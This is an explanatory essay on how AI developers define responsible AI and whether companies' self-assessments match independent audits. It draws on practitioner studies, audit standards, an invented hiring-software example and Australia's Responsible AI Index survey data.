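# How developers define responsible AI and whether their self-assessments match audit results

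## Self-assessments, audits and what it means for them to match

Responsible AI refers to practices meant to make artificial intelligence systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. Development teams disagree about the details, but many companies that build AI say they follow such practices, and many score how well they do so. Companies often produce these scores themselves, so customers, regulators and the people affected by the systems have reason to ask whether an independent assessor looking at the same company would reach the same result.

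Larkfield, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. Its managers fill in a questionnaire and announce that the company scores 4 out of 5 on responsible AI. They may be making a claim about policy (Larkfield has a written fairness policy and a review board), practice (engineers test every release for bias and keep the results) or outcome (the software treats applicants fairly). Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company can write a policy and never carry it out, test diligently and still ship a biased product, or ship a fair product without a written policy.

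### How a company arrives at a 4

A self-assessment is an organisation's judgement of its own practices or systems, made by survey, checklist or internal test. It often takes the form of a maturity model, a scale of stages from ad hoc efforts to fully embedded ones. Technology managers have used such scales since the 1980s. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one for AI, based on a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its scoring rules show what can contribute to a score of 4.

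The evaluator works through up to 60 statements, for instance that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its systems. The evaluator then grades the company low, medium or high on three metrics. Coverage is how much of the recommended activity the company carries out. Robustness is whether it does so regularly, across the whole company, with trained people and enough money. Input diversity is whether a range of people inside and outside the company contribute. A low grade is worth one point, a medium two and a high three. A total of nine points gives a score of 5, eight points (two highs and a medium) gives a 4, and six or seven gives a 3.

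That sum doesn't depend on whether the software is fair. Dotan and colleagues deliberately left outcomes out because fairness varies so much with context that they wanted organisations to interpret it for themselves. They accept that, as a result, a company can look mature and still do harm. They also expect evaluators to differ widely over what counts as evidence and how much each piece proves.

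An average can also hide differences between the four pillars of the NIST framework: governing (setting policy across the organisation), mapping (learning what the risks are), measuring them and managing them. If Larkfield scored 5 for governing and managing but 3 for mapping and measuring, its average would be 4. Dotan and colleagues warn about a more extreme version of this profile, in which a company manages risks that it does not understand. High marks for governing and low marks everywhere else may point to policies that nobody carries out. Dotan and colleagues cite figures from 2022 in which 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, dedicated staff or thought leadership, while 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Those figures are old and rely on what companies chose to report, but they give some idea of how wide the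 gap between policy and practice can be.

### Who does the checking

The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that makes the thing also checks it. In a second-party assessment, a customer, or someone else with a user's interest in the thing, checks it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. For Larkfield, the three assessors might be its own ethics team, a supermarket chain thinking of buying the software, and an outside laboratory. A consultant who checks Larkfield on its behalf and under its direction is still doing first-party work, because Larkfield controls the assessment.

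Writers on AI use these terms in other ways. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired audit firms, including the big accounting firms, as second-party. The classification of regulators also varies. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes regulatory audits as third-party. Below, "third-party" has the ISO/IEC sense. The developer may therefore be paying a third-party auditor, so it is worth checking who paid for an audit.

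Payment matters because an auditor can be independent without being impartial. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another party's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the result, which can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A laboratory that Larkfield does not control may still hope that Larkfield will hire it again next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable systems, argues that payment should never depend on the findings, but that this rule alone is too weak because an auditor may believe that future work depends on them. It would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and prevent audit firms from relying on one client for much of their revenue. Other fields typically set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

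Some of this is already law for large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act's audit rules, which appear in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbid fees that depend on the result, bar an auditor from serving the same company for more than 10 consecutive years, and require the auditor to promise not to sell that company certain other services for 12 months after the audit.

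Many companies also have internal audit departments, and ISO calls their work auditing. ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they examine where practicable, a requirement that managers filling in surveys don't face. Outsiders still trust internal audits less. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) attribute this partly to organisations using different methods and partly to the results rarely being shared outside the organisation. From here on, "audit" means a check by someone independent of the party being examined, and an internal audit counts as a careful kind of self-assessment.

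### What makes a check an audit

ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it satisfies stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. If a laboratory runs 10,000 sample CVs through Larkfield's software and reports which groups the software favours, that is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent auditor compares the figures with a requirement set beforehand and reports whether Larkfield meets it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds two conditions. The auditor must have formal access to the system, and the audit must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that people can act on.

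Certification is a statement that a third party issues after deciding that requirements are met. ISO/IEC call such a statement a declaration when a company issues it about itself. Both cover only their stated scope, so a certificate for Larkfield's management procedures does not cover the software.

In outside scoring, researchers, journalists or campaigners rate a company against a rubric using only public information. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits such outsiders with exposing weaknesses in AI systems, but notes that their work is not conventionally considered auditing. This convention is loose. Verma and colleagues, for example, use the term audit for the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending.

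Researchers who write about audits are not much stricter. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for work on auditing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or theorised about an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also found large gaps between this work and what older industries expect of an audit. Aerospace audits are expected to have independent external auditors, a traceable process tied to a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft.

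### Why the criteria come first

ISO/IEC specify that the requirements exist before the audit starts, explaining that the auditor otherwise does not know what information to collect. Setting them in advance also stops people from picking whichever measure makes the software look good. Suppose there are five reasonable measures of fairness, and Larkfield's software has an even chance of passing each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, so somebody who chose the measure after seeing the results could nearly always report a pass. Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the temptation to choose afterwards would remain.

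UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment service for clinical AI in which assessors lock their test scenarios, model answers and scoring criteria before they look at any output. The applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice, pre-registration, which they borrow from the sciences. They also want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. Auditors can do both if they disclose which questions they added later.

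Criteria that are set early can still be bad. ISO allows an organisation's own policies to serve as audit criteria, so Larkfield could adopt a policy of running one bias test a year, run the test, and pass a properly conducted audit of whether it follows that policy.

### When two results can be compared

A self-assessment can be meaningfully compared with an audit only if both cover the same organisation, object and period and use the same criteria.

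The self-assessment and the audit must cover the same organisations, and surveys can easily fail to meet this condition. If one group of companies rates itself and auditors examine a different group, the gap between the averages may come from differences between the groups.

Getting the object of assessment right is harder, because a company has more systems than its best-known product. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that correctly finds a flagship system well controlled while a riskier internal one goes unexamined. That finding misleads anyone who takes it as a verdict on the whole company. Similarly, a model that behaves well alone may behave badly once engineers connect it to other software. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system, so much of the available evidence may be about the wrong object.

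A 4 on a maturity scale and a pass on a bias test rest on different criteria, so one can't be converted into the other. But an auditor can check the specific claims behind the score. If Larkfield's 4 rests partly on the claim that engineers test every release for bias, the auditor can ask to see the tests.

The timing of an assessment matters more for AI than for most products because a developer can loosen a filter, add a tool or send some users to a different model without a new launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A self-assessment from January and an audit from November can therefore differ even if both were accurate when they were made.

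When all four conditions hold, a mismatch means that at least one of the results is wrong, though the error may be an honest mistake rather than a false claim. Agreement can also mislead, because an auditor who relied on Larkfield's written assurances will tend to agree with Larkfield. For that reason, some auditors and researchers want every audit to include an assurance level, which states how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

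### Ranking the comparisons

Few real comparisons meet every condition, and they vary widely in how much independent evidence they use. The table ranks the available kinds of comparison from weakest to strongest, using Larkfield's claims that its engineers test every release and that its software is fair as examples. Each case in the following sections fits somewhere in this ranking.

| Comparison | What it would look like for Larkfield | What a contradiction would show |
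|---|---|---|
| Self-rating against self-reported practices | Managers give the company a 4, then answer questions about which tests engineers run | The company's own answers do not fit together |
| Claims against public documents | Researchers search for published test results | The company has not backed the claim in public |
| Claims against independent tests | A laboratory runs its own CVs through the software | The software does not behave as claimed, at least in the laboratory's conditions |
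| Claims against evidence seen from inside | An auditor reads the test logs, reruns some tests and interviews engineers | The company does not do what it claims, or does it badly |

Even the weakest comparison, between a company's self-rating and its own list of practices, can be useful. A company has little reason to understate its practices, so a high rating alongside a short list suggests that the rating is too high. If the list is long, a high rating shows only that the company's answers are consistent.

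When an assessment uses public documents, an outsider judges the company, but the company has chosen what to publish. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence to the contrary. A missing document is only a lack of evidence, since Larkfield's engineers may test every release without publishing the results.

Independent tests do not depend on the company's word about its results, but a laboratory can test only the versions it can get, and developers may keep some systems for internal use. Evidence from inside the company can cover those systems and show whether practice matches policy. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and ask staff how decisions are really made. But the company grants that access and can keep it narrow. An inside review that consists mainly of reading what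 managers hand over may be less useful than a good test from outside.

The order also depends on the kind of claim. If Larkfield says that its software is fair, a well-designed independent test is better evidence than any number of internal minutes. If it says that engineers test every release, testing the software can't show whether that is true, so somebody has to check the records.

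## How development teams define responsible AI

Larkfield's managers have to decide what "responsible AI" covers before they can score the company on it. They might take it to mean protecting applicants' data, treating men and women alike, explaining each ranking, or just obeying the law. Their score depends on the definition they choose, but readers can't tell from a score of 4 which definition they used.

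Most of the evidence on how teams choose comes from asking practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and managers who build AI products. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of these people, dating from 2019 to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies of people working in industry, which excluded papers that only built or tested a tool.

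### What practitioners told researchers

Researchers used interviews in 106 of the 161 papers reviewed, with 27 participants on average, while 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two reported controlled experiments. The review is therefore better evidence of how practitioners describe their work than of what they do, which makes it a weak check on companies' claims.

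The participants also come from few regions. About 80% of the papers included people in the United States and 38.5% included people in the UK or elsewhere in Europe, while only nine papers included anyone in Asia. (Another passage in the review puts the US share at 38.42% and the UK share at 14.21%, with no explanation for the difference.) Most of the studies concern older systems that predict or classify, so their findings may not apply well to the companies that build today's chatbots and agents. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but aren't independent of it.

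Within those limits, Deng and colleagues found a clear rise in awareness, which they define as recognising that ideas such as fairness and explainability exist and matter to the organisation. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not connected these ideas with their own work until a researcher brought them up. More recent participants could usually explain why the ideas mattered, even when responsible AI was not their job. Many of the comparisons over time involve different people, so the most persuasive may be the one by Vaast, who returned in 2023 to the 26 practitioners from a 2020 study. The practitioners described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

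Responsible AI has also become a profession. Early studies describe developers who found bias by chance or raised it in casual conversation. Since 2023, researchers have found responsible AI engineers and AI policy analysts, teams with their own fairness testing procedures, and staff whose performance targets include good documentation.

More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, often lack the expertise to do it well. Some who wanted to use fairness software could not tell its measures apart. Others deleted sex from their data and assumed that this dealt with the bias, although a model can often infer sex from other details. Balayn and colleagues found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A similar number of papers report that employers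 give the work too little support.

A questionnaire can easily miss whether staff understand their fairness tools. Larkfield's staff could truthfully answer that they know about fairness, that somebody is in charge of it and that they run a fairness toolkit, and still not understand the toolkit's results.

### Privacy first, then disagreement

In four of the 161 papers, practitioners compared responsible AI principles with one another. Deng and colleagues report that privacy ranked first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked high in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) and *AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2022), but below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in the surveys by Pant and colleagues (2024) and Olson and colleagues (2025). Deng and colleagues attribute the differences to who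 took part and in what setting.

Even privacy's first place is doubtful. In the 2022 version of Khan and colleagues' results, transparency ranked first, with support from 77.8% of respondents, followed by accountability at 71.7% and privacy at 69.7%. The survey also doesn't isolate developers' views, because legal practitioners were the largest group, at 29% of the 99 respondents.

The survey by Jakesch and colleagues illustrates how much the answer depends on the question. They recruited 743 people who matched the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. After attention checks, 516, 607 and 140 remained in the respective groups. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values in four scenarios such as medical diagnosis and film recommendation, and said which value should take priority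 when two conflicted.

In the first task, 76% of the US sample chose safety as one of their five values, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. In the scenarios, they rated the values, including privacy and safety, as less important on average than the public did. But when fairness and privacy conflicted, all three groups tended to favour privacy. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), which compares the priorities of language models with those of people, privacy also ranks first for both practitioners and a US-representative sample.

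Jakesch and colleagues estimate that practitioners' more liberal politics explain about 27% of the difference between them and the public over fairness. Of the practitioners surveyed, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the US sample. Practitioners also favoured fairness more than the public did when it conflicted with performance, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for people's backgrounds. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at one large technology company, so the sample does not represent the industry. The survey also predates ChatGPT and is best treated as historical evidence. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that developers will choose the public's definition without consulting the public.

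In interviews, practitioners emphasized the principles in a different order again. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, 2024) collected accounts from 25 people on four AI projects at one large South American software company. They often addressed fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, paid less attention to transparency and accountability, and never mentioned privacy or security. But the interviewers asked how teams identify bias and prevent discrimination, not about responsible AI directly. Those questions would lead people to talk about fairness, and privacy may have gone unmentioned only because nobody asked about it. Practitioners who talked about fairness also did not always test for it. One participant said that the team had never had a stage for finding out whether there was any bias.

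Studies conflict on how much developers care about fairness. It came up in only 10 of the 21 interviews in the earlier *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), while reliability and safety came up in 19 and transparency in 18.

### Where a team's definition comes from

Law explains much of why privacy ranks so high. Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners often traced their familiarity with privacy and security to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In the US and UK, practitioners more often said they first became aware of these issues through company policies and public discussion. Australian practitioners pointed to their government's AI ethics principles.

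National culture seems to matter too, though there is less evidence for this. Sloane and colleagues linked German practitioners' ethical frameworks to the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a firm operates. Norwegian practitioners stressed listening to users during design, consistent with a national tradition of participatory design. In Di's comparison of technology workers in China and the US, the Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but the answers could equally reflect a different idea of what responsible technology is for. Only nine papers include participants from Asia, so there is little evidence to decide between these explanations.

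Companies' lists of values also differ from international ones. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations and describe responsible AI as an umbrella term for many values, principles and actions. Large technology companies commonly choose fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Varanasi and Goyal see little overlap between these and the values in UNESCO's framework, which include non-maleficence (avoiding harm), diversity, inclusion and harmony. The lists are probably more alike than their labels suggest, since fairness and inclusion are closely related. Still, a company that writes its own list can omit the values it would find hardest to demonstrate and assess itself only on the rest.

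Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, presented three dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. The researchers expected participants to answer in terms of the 12 values that Jakesch and colleagues had used. Most participants rarely mentioned those values and instead argued from the law, company policy or ordinary business practice.

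Roberts and Zarrin sorted the arguments into three frameworks. Customer-centric arguments appealed to legality, business interests and the customer's right to choose. Design-centric arguments relied on technical safeguards and human oversight, and ethics-centric arguments held that a lawful product could still be wrong. Most participants favoured one framework throughout. A software engineer who took the customer-centric position asked whether it would be OneNote's fault if somebody used the note-taking program to plan a robbery. On that view, a developer acts responsibly by supplying a lawful, trustworthy tool, and the customer is responsible for how it is used. Eleven half-hour interviews cannot show how common the view is, but a company that held it could rate itself fully responsible without checking how anyone used its product.

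### Work that developers place outside the term

A team can also accept its employer's definition but decide that it does not apply to its own work. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one technology organisation in 2023 by observing 15 meetings and working sessions and interviewing staff. The organisation had a governance team that supplied templates and training and coached people through them. Nahar and colleagues call such advocates "champions", but they focused more on "non-champions", people with no formal role in responsible AI and no prior enthusiasm for it.

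When researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, he or she immediately said there were none. Another skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and filled in only the part that helped with the task. One team completed its assessment templates after the fact, only to show clients it had complied. An auditor who checked only whether the templates existed would have found no problems.

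Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Stories about unfair AI are usually about race or gender, so people whose projects involve neither may conclude that they have nothing to consider, even if their systems could invade people's privacy or endanger them. This is a conjecture based on a single organisation, where the researchers could take notes but not record.

They then ran an experiment that bears on how much thought goes into such answers. Twenty-nine practitioners, mostly non-champions, used part of a Microsoft assessment form to look for possible harms in their own projects. Everyone began without help. For a second part, some read plain stories about how their system might hurt people, and others read stories written to be concrete, severe and surprising. A language model generated both kinds. Practitioners who read the vivid stories averaged 16.6 minutes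 and 2.3 harms on this part, compared with 8.3 minutes and 1.3 harms for those who read the plain ones.

The stories always came second, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and a longer list of imagined harms doesn't prove that any of them will happen. But if people can spend twice as long on a question about their own work when they read vivid stories instead of plain ones, an answer of "not applicable" may mainly reflect how little time someone spent considering the question.

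Developers also have reason to place responsibility on others because the work of building AI is divided among companies. Deng and colleagues describe products that combine models, data and components from several firms. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no access to data about the people who use a product built on it, and the product's developer may know little about how the model was designed. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can see little of others' decisions and it is unclear who is responsible.

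Suppose Larkfield builds its ranking software on another company's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The model's developer can say that fairness in hiring depends on the application. Larkfield can say that any bias came with the model and that the chain makes the final decision. The chain can say that it bought the software from specialists. All three could leave the same problem out of their self-assessments, and each assessment would look complete. Someone testing one company for bias might also find that another owns the data they need.

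### Responsible AI as situated practice

Researchers have often described a gap between companies' principles and their teams' work. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations for this gap, including divisions between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and proposes a form of impact assessment to close it. Describing the problem as a gap suggests that the principles are clear enough and that the difficulty lies in applying them.

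In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what privacy or harm requires of them as they deal with particular data, users and pressures, rather than starting a project with ready-made principles. Their profession and employer influence which problems they notice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also argue that choices that look purely technical, such as which data to use as a proxy for something that can't be measured directly, are ethical choices too.

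The evidence comes from 14 interviews, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, with people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. People in this field share a strong moral purpose, so their disagreements are unlikely to come from indifference. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be exploited, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, collects no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Another participant, who works with intelligence from the dark web, protected the data they already held but would use any trace that might expose exploitation, whatever the repercussions. The two participants had different views of what privacy required, and neither system is easily described as a faulty version of the other.

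Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can disappear. People may not notice it, or may judge that something else matters more. They may lack the money or authority to act, or pass the responsibility to someone else, as one developer did by leaving ethics to whoever applies a technology. Finally, a concern may only partly influence a design, or may influence a system that nobody deploys or maintains.

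Auditors need criteria before they start, but if every team defines responsibility for itself, any team could pass by its own standards. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers document the reasoning behind their decisions, including the concerns they raised, the trade-offs they made and the alternatives they rejected. An auditor could require such a record in advance without dictating what the team should decide. Larkfield, for example, might have to list the concerns raised before each release, who decided on them, the reasons and what changed in the software. The auditor could trace a sample of concerns from the meeting notes to the code, then ask staff in private whether any had been left out.

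Such an audit could catch things that a test of the finished product would miss. One team in the study was developing a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation, and considered collecting photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported this, but the team decided that photographs carried too much risk for the workers. Someone testing the tool would see that it holds no photographs, but could not tell whether the team had rejected them or never considered them, which matters if a later team thinks of adding them.

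The record would not help with a concern that nobody noticed. When interviewers asked a participant involved in data-driven investigations whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the participant had nothing to add. To discover that omission, an auditor would need a list of possible harms from outside the team, and a set of principles is roughly such a list. Teams can also write their records afterwards, as one team in the study by Nahar and colleagues did with its templates. Even a carefully argued decision can lead to an unfair system.

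The argument does not eliminate the gap, either. Two participants wanted closer contact with survivors or with the people who would use or be affected by their tools but did not get it, in one case for lack of resources. Another, from a commercial company, said that revenue had to come first. They seem to have understood the principle but been unable or unwilling to act on it, as the older account would predict. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and interviewed no survivors, so they can show that meanings vary but not how often that variation, rather than money or neglect, explains what a team builds. Auditors would do best to use decision records in addition to fixed criteria.

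### One system, two definitions

Suppose two teams at Larkfield judge the same version of its software, as used by a company that interviews every applicant who scores above a cutoff and rejects the rest.

The first team defines responsible AI as privacy. Its test requires the software to collect no sensitive data, such as an applicant's sex or ethnicity, and to delete every CV within 90 days. The team inspects the database, finds no sensitive data and no CVs older than 90 days, and passes the software.

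The second team defines responsible AI as equal error rates. The software can err by rejecting a qualified applicant or by selecting an unqualified one. The team decides in advance that neither error rate may differ between men and women by more than five percentage points. Since Larkfield does not know applicants' sex, the team recruits 1,000 men and 1,000 women who agree to state theirs for the test. Experienced recruiters decide who is qualified without seeing the software's scores.

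| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants whom the software rejects | 40 (10%) | 100 (25%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Unqualified applicants whom the software selects | 60 (10%) | 60 (10%) |

The software selects unqualified men and women at the same rate, but it rejects qualified women two and a half times as often as qualified men. The difference of 15 points is three times the limit, so the system fails. It could do this without any data on sex, for instance by marking down career breaks if more of the women had taken them. (The recruiters may have biases of their own, so even this test depends on whom the team trusts to say who is qualified.)

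Both results are correct. The first team could not have found the problem in Larkfield's own records, because it had made sure the company did not hold the necessary data. If Larkfield asks all applicants for their sex to monitor and correct the error rates, the software may pass the second test, but it will fail the first. Jakesch and colleagues presented the same conflict to their respondents, who tended to choose privacy. Larkfield might satisfy both teams by correcting the software and paying an outside laboratory to repeat the test with volunteers before each release, so that the company never holds the data.

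## Confidence and practice in Australia's Responsible AI Index

Larkfield's two teams reached opposite results because each wrote its own test. A survey can avoid that problem by asking every organisation about the same list of practices. Fifth Quadrant, an Australian research company, has published a survey of this kind since 2021. The Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored the latest edition, the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). Respondents report which practices their organisation has adopted and rate how well it is doing, so readers can compare the two. Both answers come from the same person, and no auditor checked either.

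In April and early May 2025, 418 people completed the 15-minute online survey. Each had significant influence over AI strategy at an Australian organisation that had at least 20 employees and was using or introducing AI. About two-thirds of the organisations used systems from outside vendors and about a third built their own, so the results are better evidence about organisations that use AI than about those that develop it.

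### How an organisation gets its score

The survey lists 45 practices, such as reviewing training data for bias or setting up a committee on AI risk. An organisation earns two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. The practices fall into five dimensions: accountability and oversight (13 practices), safety and resilience (11), transparency (8), fairness (7), and explainability and contestability (6), which concerns whether people can understand and challenge an AI system's decisions. Fifth Quadrant rescales each dimension to 20 points and adds them up for a score out of 100.

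Since the dimensions carry equal weight, a practice counts for more in a dimension with fewer practices. Implementing one practice adds about 1.5 points under accountability and 3.3 under explainability. Planned practices also earn points. An organisation that planned to adopt all 45 practices and had implemented none would score 50, enough to place it in the "Implementing" band.

| Band | Score | Share of organisations | Average score | Practices implemented, on average | Self-rated capability, out of 10 |
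|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | 16 | 4–5 | 6.5 |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 37 | 11–12 | 7.3 |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | 57 | 18–19 | 7.9 |
| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | 81 | 32–33 | 8.0 |

The mean score was 43, one point lower than in 2024, a change small enough to be due to chance. The band averages imply that the average organisation had implemented about 14 of the 45 practices. Those 14 would be worth roughly 32 points, so about a quarter of the mean score comes from practices that organisations had not yet implemented.

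Policies were much more common than practices. Of the organisations surveyed, 94% said they had some AI standard or guideline. Even in the Emerging band, where organisations had implemented four or five practices on average, 81% said they had one.

### Confidence and implementation, area by area

The 2025 edition follows the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the Australian government released in September 2024. The standard has ten "guardrails", or broad recommendations, on subjects such as testing and human oversight. Fifth Quadrant asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance from 0 to 10 on 13 statements covering nine of the guardrails, leaving out supply chain transparency. It labelled a rating of 8 or more "high confidence" and paired each statement with one of the 45 practices.

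| What respondents rated | Highly confident | Practice used for comparison | Implemented | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control or intervention | 58% | Specific oversight and control measures | 23% | 35 |
| Training in ethics and bias | 54% | Required training for developers and deployers | 24% | 30 |
| Data governance | 59% | Tracing where data came from | 30% | 29 |
| Explaining and contesting decisions | 57% | Recourse for people whom AI harms | 30% | 27 |
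| Leadership accountability | 51% | Clearly designated roles | 25% | 26 |
| Resources and training | 50% | Required training for developers and deployers | 24% | 26 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 56% | Ongoing auditing and performance monitoring | 31% | 25 |
| Risk management | 51% | Impact assessments | 30% | 21 |
| Testing | 54% | Regular, rigorous testing | 34% | 20 |
| Keeping AI strategy up to date | 52% | Best practice guidelines | 36% | 16 |
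| Engaging diverse stakeholders | 48% | Engaging diverse external stakeholders | 34% | 14 |
| Telling people about AI use | 54% | Informing stakeholders about AI use | 41% | 13 |
| Structured records | 52% | Documenting AI development | 49% | 3 |

Human oversight has the widest gap. Fifth Quadrant also highlights testing and monitoring, reporting a 33-point gap, but its own percentages give gaps of 20 and 25 points. It reports a 25-point gap for data governance, but the percentages give 29.

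The size of each gap depends heavily on which practice is used to represent the area. The 23% for human oversight refers to measures designed for AI that learns or acts autonomously, which an organisation that uses AI only to sort invoices may not need. A larger share, 37%, had mechanisms for people to intervene in AI decisions, which is closer to what the confidence statement describes. Using that figure reduces the gap from 35 points to 21.

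Still, the choice of practices doesn't explain the whole pattern. Confidence exceeds implementation of even the most widely adopted practice under each of the nine guardrails, by 3 to 21 points.

The percentages also limit how many organisations could have been confident without having the matching practice. For human oversight, 58% were highly confident and 23% had specific measures, so at least 35% were highly confident without having those measures. Even when the two percentages are close, the confident organisations may not be the ones with the practice. For records, the share that were confident but had not documented their AI development could be anywhere from 3% to 51%.

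Confidence was fairly common even among organisations that had done very little. In the Emerging band, 40% of organisations were highly confident in their human oversight, but only 17% had mechanisms for human intervention. Having these mechanisms was still among the band's most common practices.

In the index, 80% of respondents agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge the use or results of their AI. When asked which practices they had implemented, however, 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions, which is almost the same claim. Some of the others may have had an informal process, such as a phone number for complaints. Otherwise it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

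The wording of the questions also affects the results. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) reported a "say-do" gap of 49 percentage points. On average, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their AI, and 29% had implemented the matching practices. Some statements and practices were only loosely matched, such as when Fifth Quadrant compared the 82% who agreed that their AI systems were human-centred with the 22% who had assessed risks and opportunities for human rights.

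The 13 gaps in the table average 22 points in 2025. Respondents also answered the older agreement questions that year, and pairing those answers with the same practices as in 2024 gives a gap of 51 points. Because the gap for the same 418 people depends on which questions we use, the 22-point average doesn't show an improvement since 2024. The surveys are good evidence that confidence exceeds reported practice, but we can't use them to measure by how much.

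### Calibrating a 5.9

Fifth Quadrant also turned the Index into an online tool that any organisation could use to assess itself. Nearly 250 did so. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports the 2026 results, which had a mean score of 44.

These organisations had done more to set up governance than to control their systems after deployment. While 53% had engaged business leaders on responsible AI and 45% had a risk or governance committee, only 21% had recourse for members of the public harmed by their AI, and 20% had robust processes for catching unintended consequences and drift, a change in a model's performance over time. The least common accountability practice was oversight designed for self-learning or autonomous systems, at 17%. Many organisations planned to do more, including 34% that planned to introduce monitoring for drift, and the Index's scoring rules award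 points for these plans before they are carried out.

It is doubtful whether Fifth Quadrant is right to infer from the two similar means, 43 and 44, that 44 is a fair reading of the country as a whole, because two quite different groups can have the same average. The organisations using the tool chose to assess themselves, and their scores were much more spread out. Of these organisations, 31% were in the Emerging band, compared with 17% in the 2025 survey, and 21% were in the Leading band, compared with 12%. They were also nearly twice as likely to have engaged their leaders (53% against 28%) but less likely to have checked training data and algorithms for bias (32% against 41%).

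The organisations rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average. Fifth Quadrant says this is close to the organisations' measured maturity and that they are not overstating their progress.

The Index score adds up practices and plans, while the self-rating is a general impression, and nobody has established which self-rating should correspond to which score. Multiplying the self-rating of 5.9 by ten gives 59, which is 15 points above the mean Index score of 44. If this conversion is right, the organisations overstate their progress.

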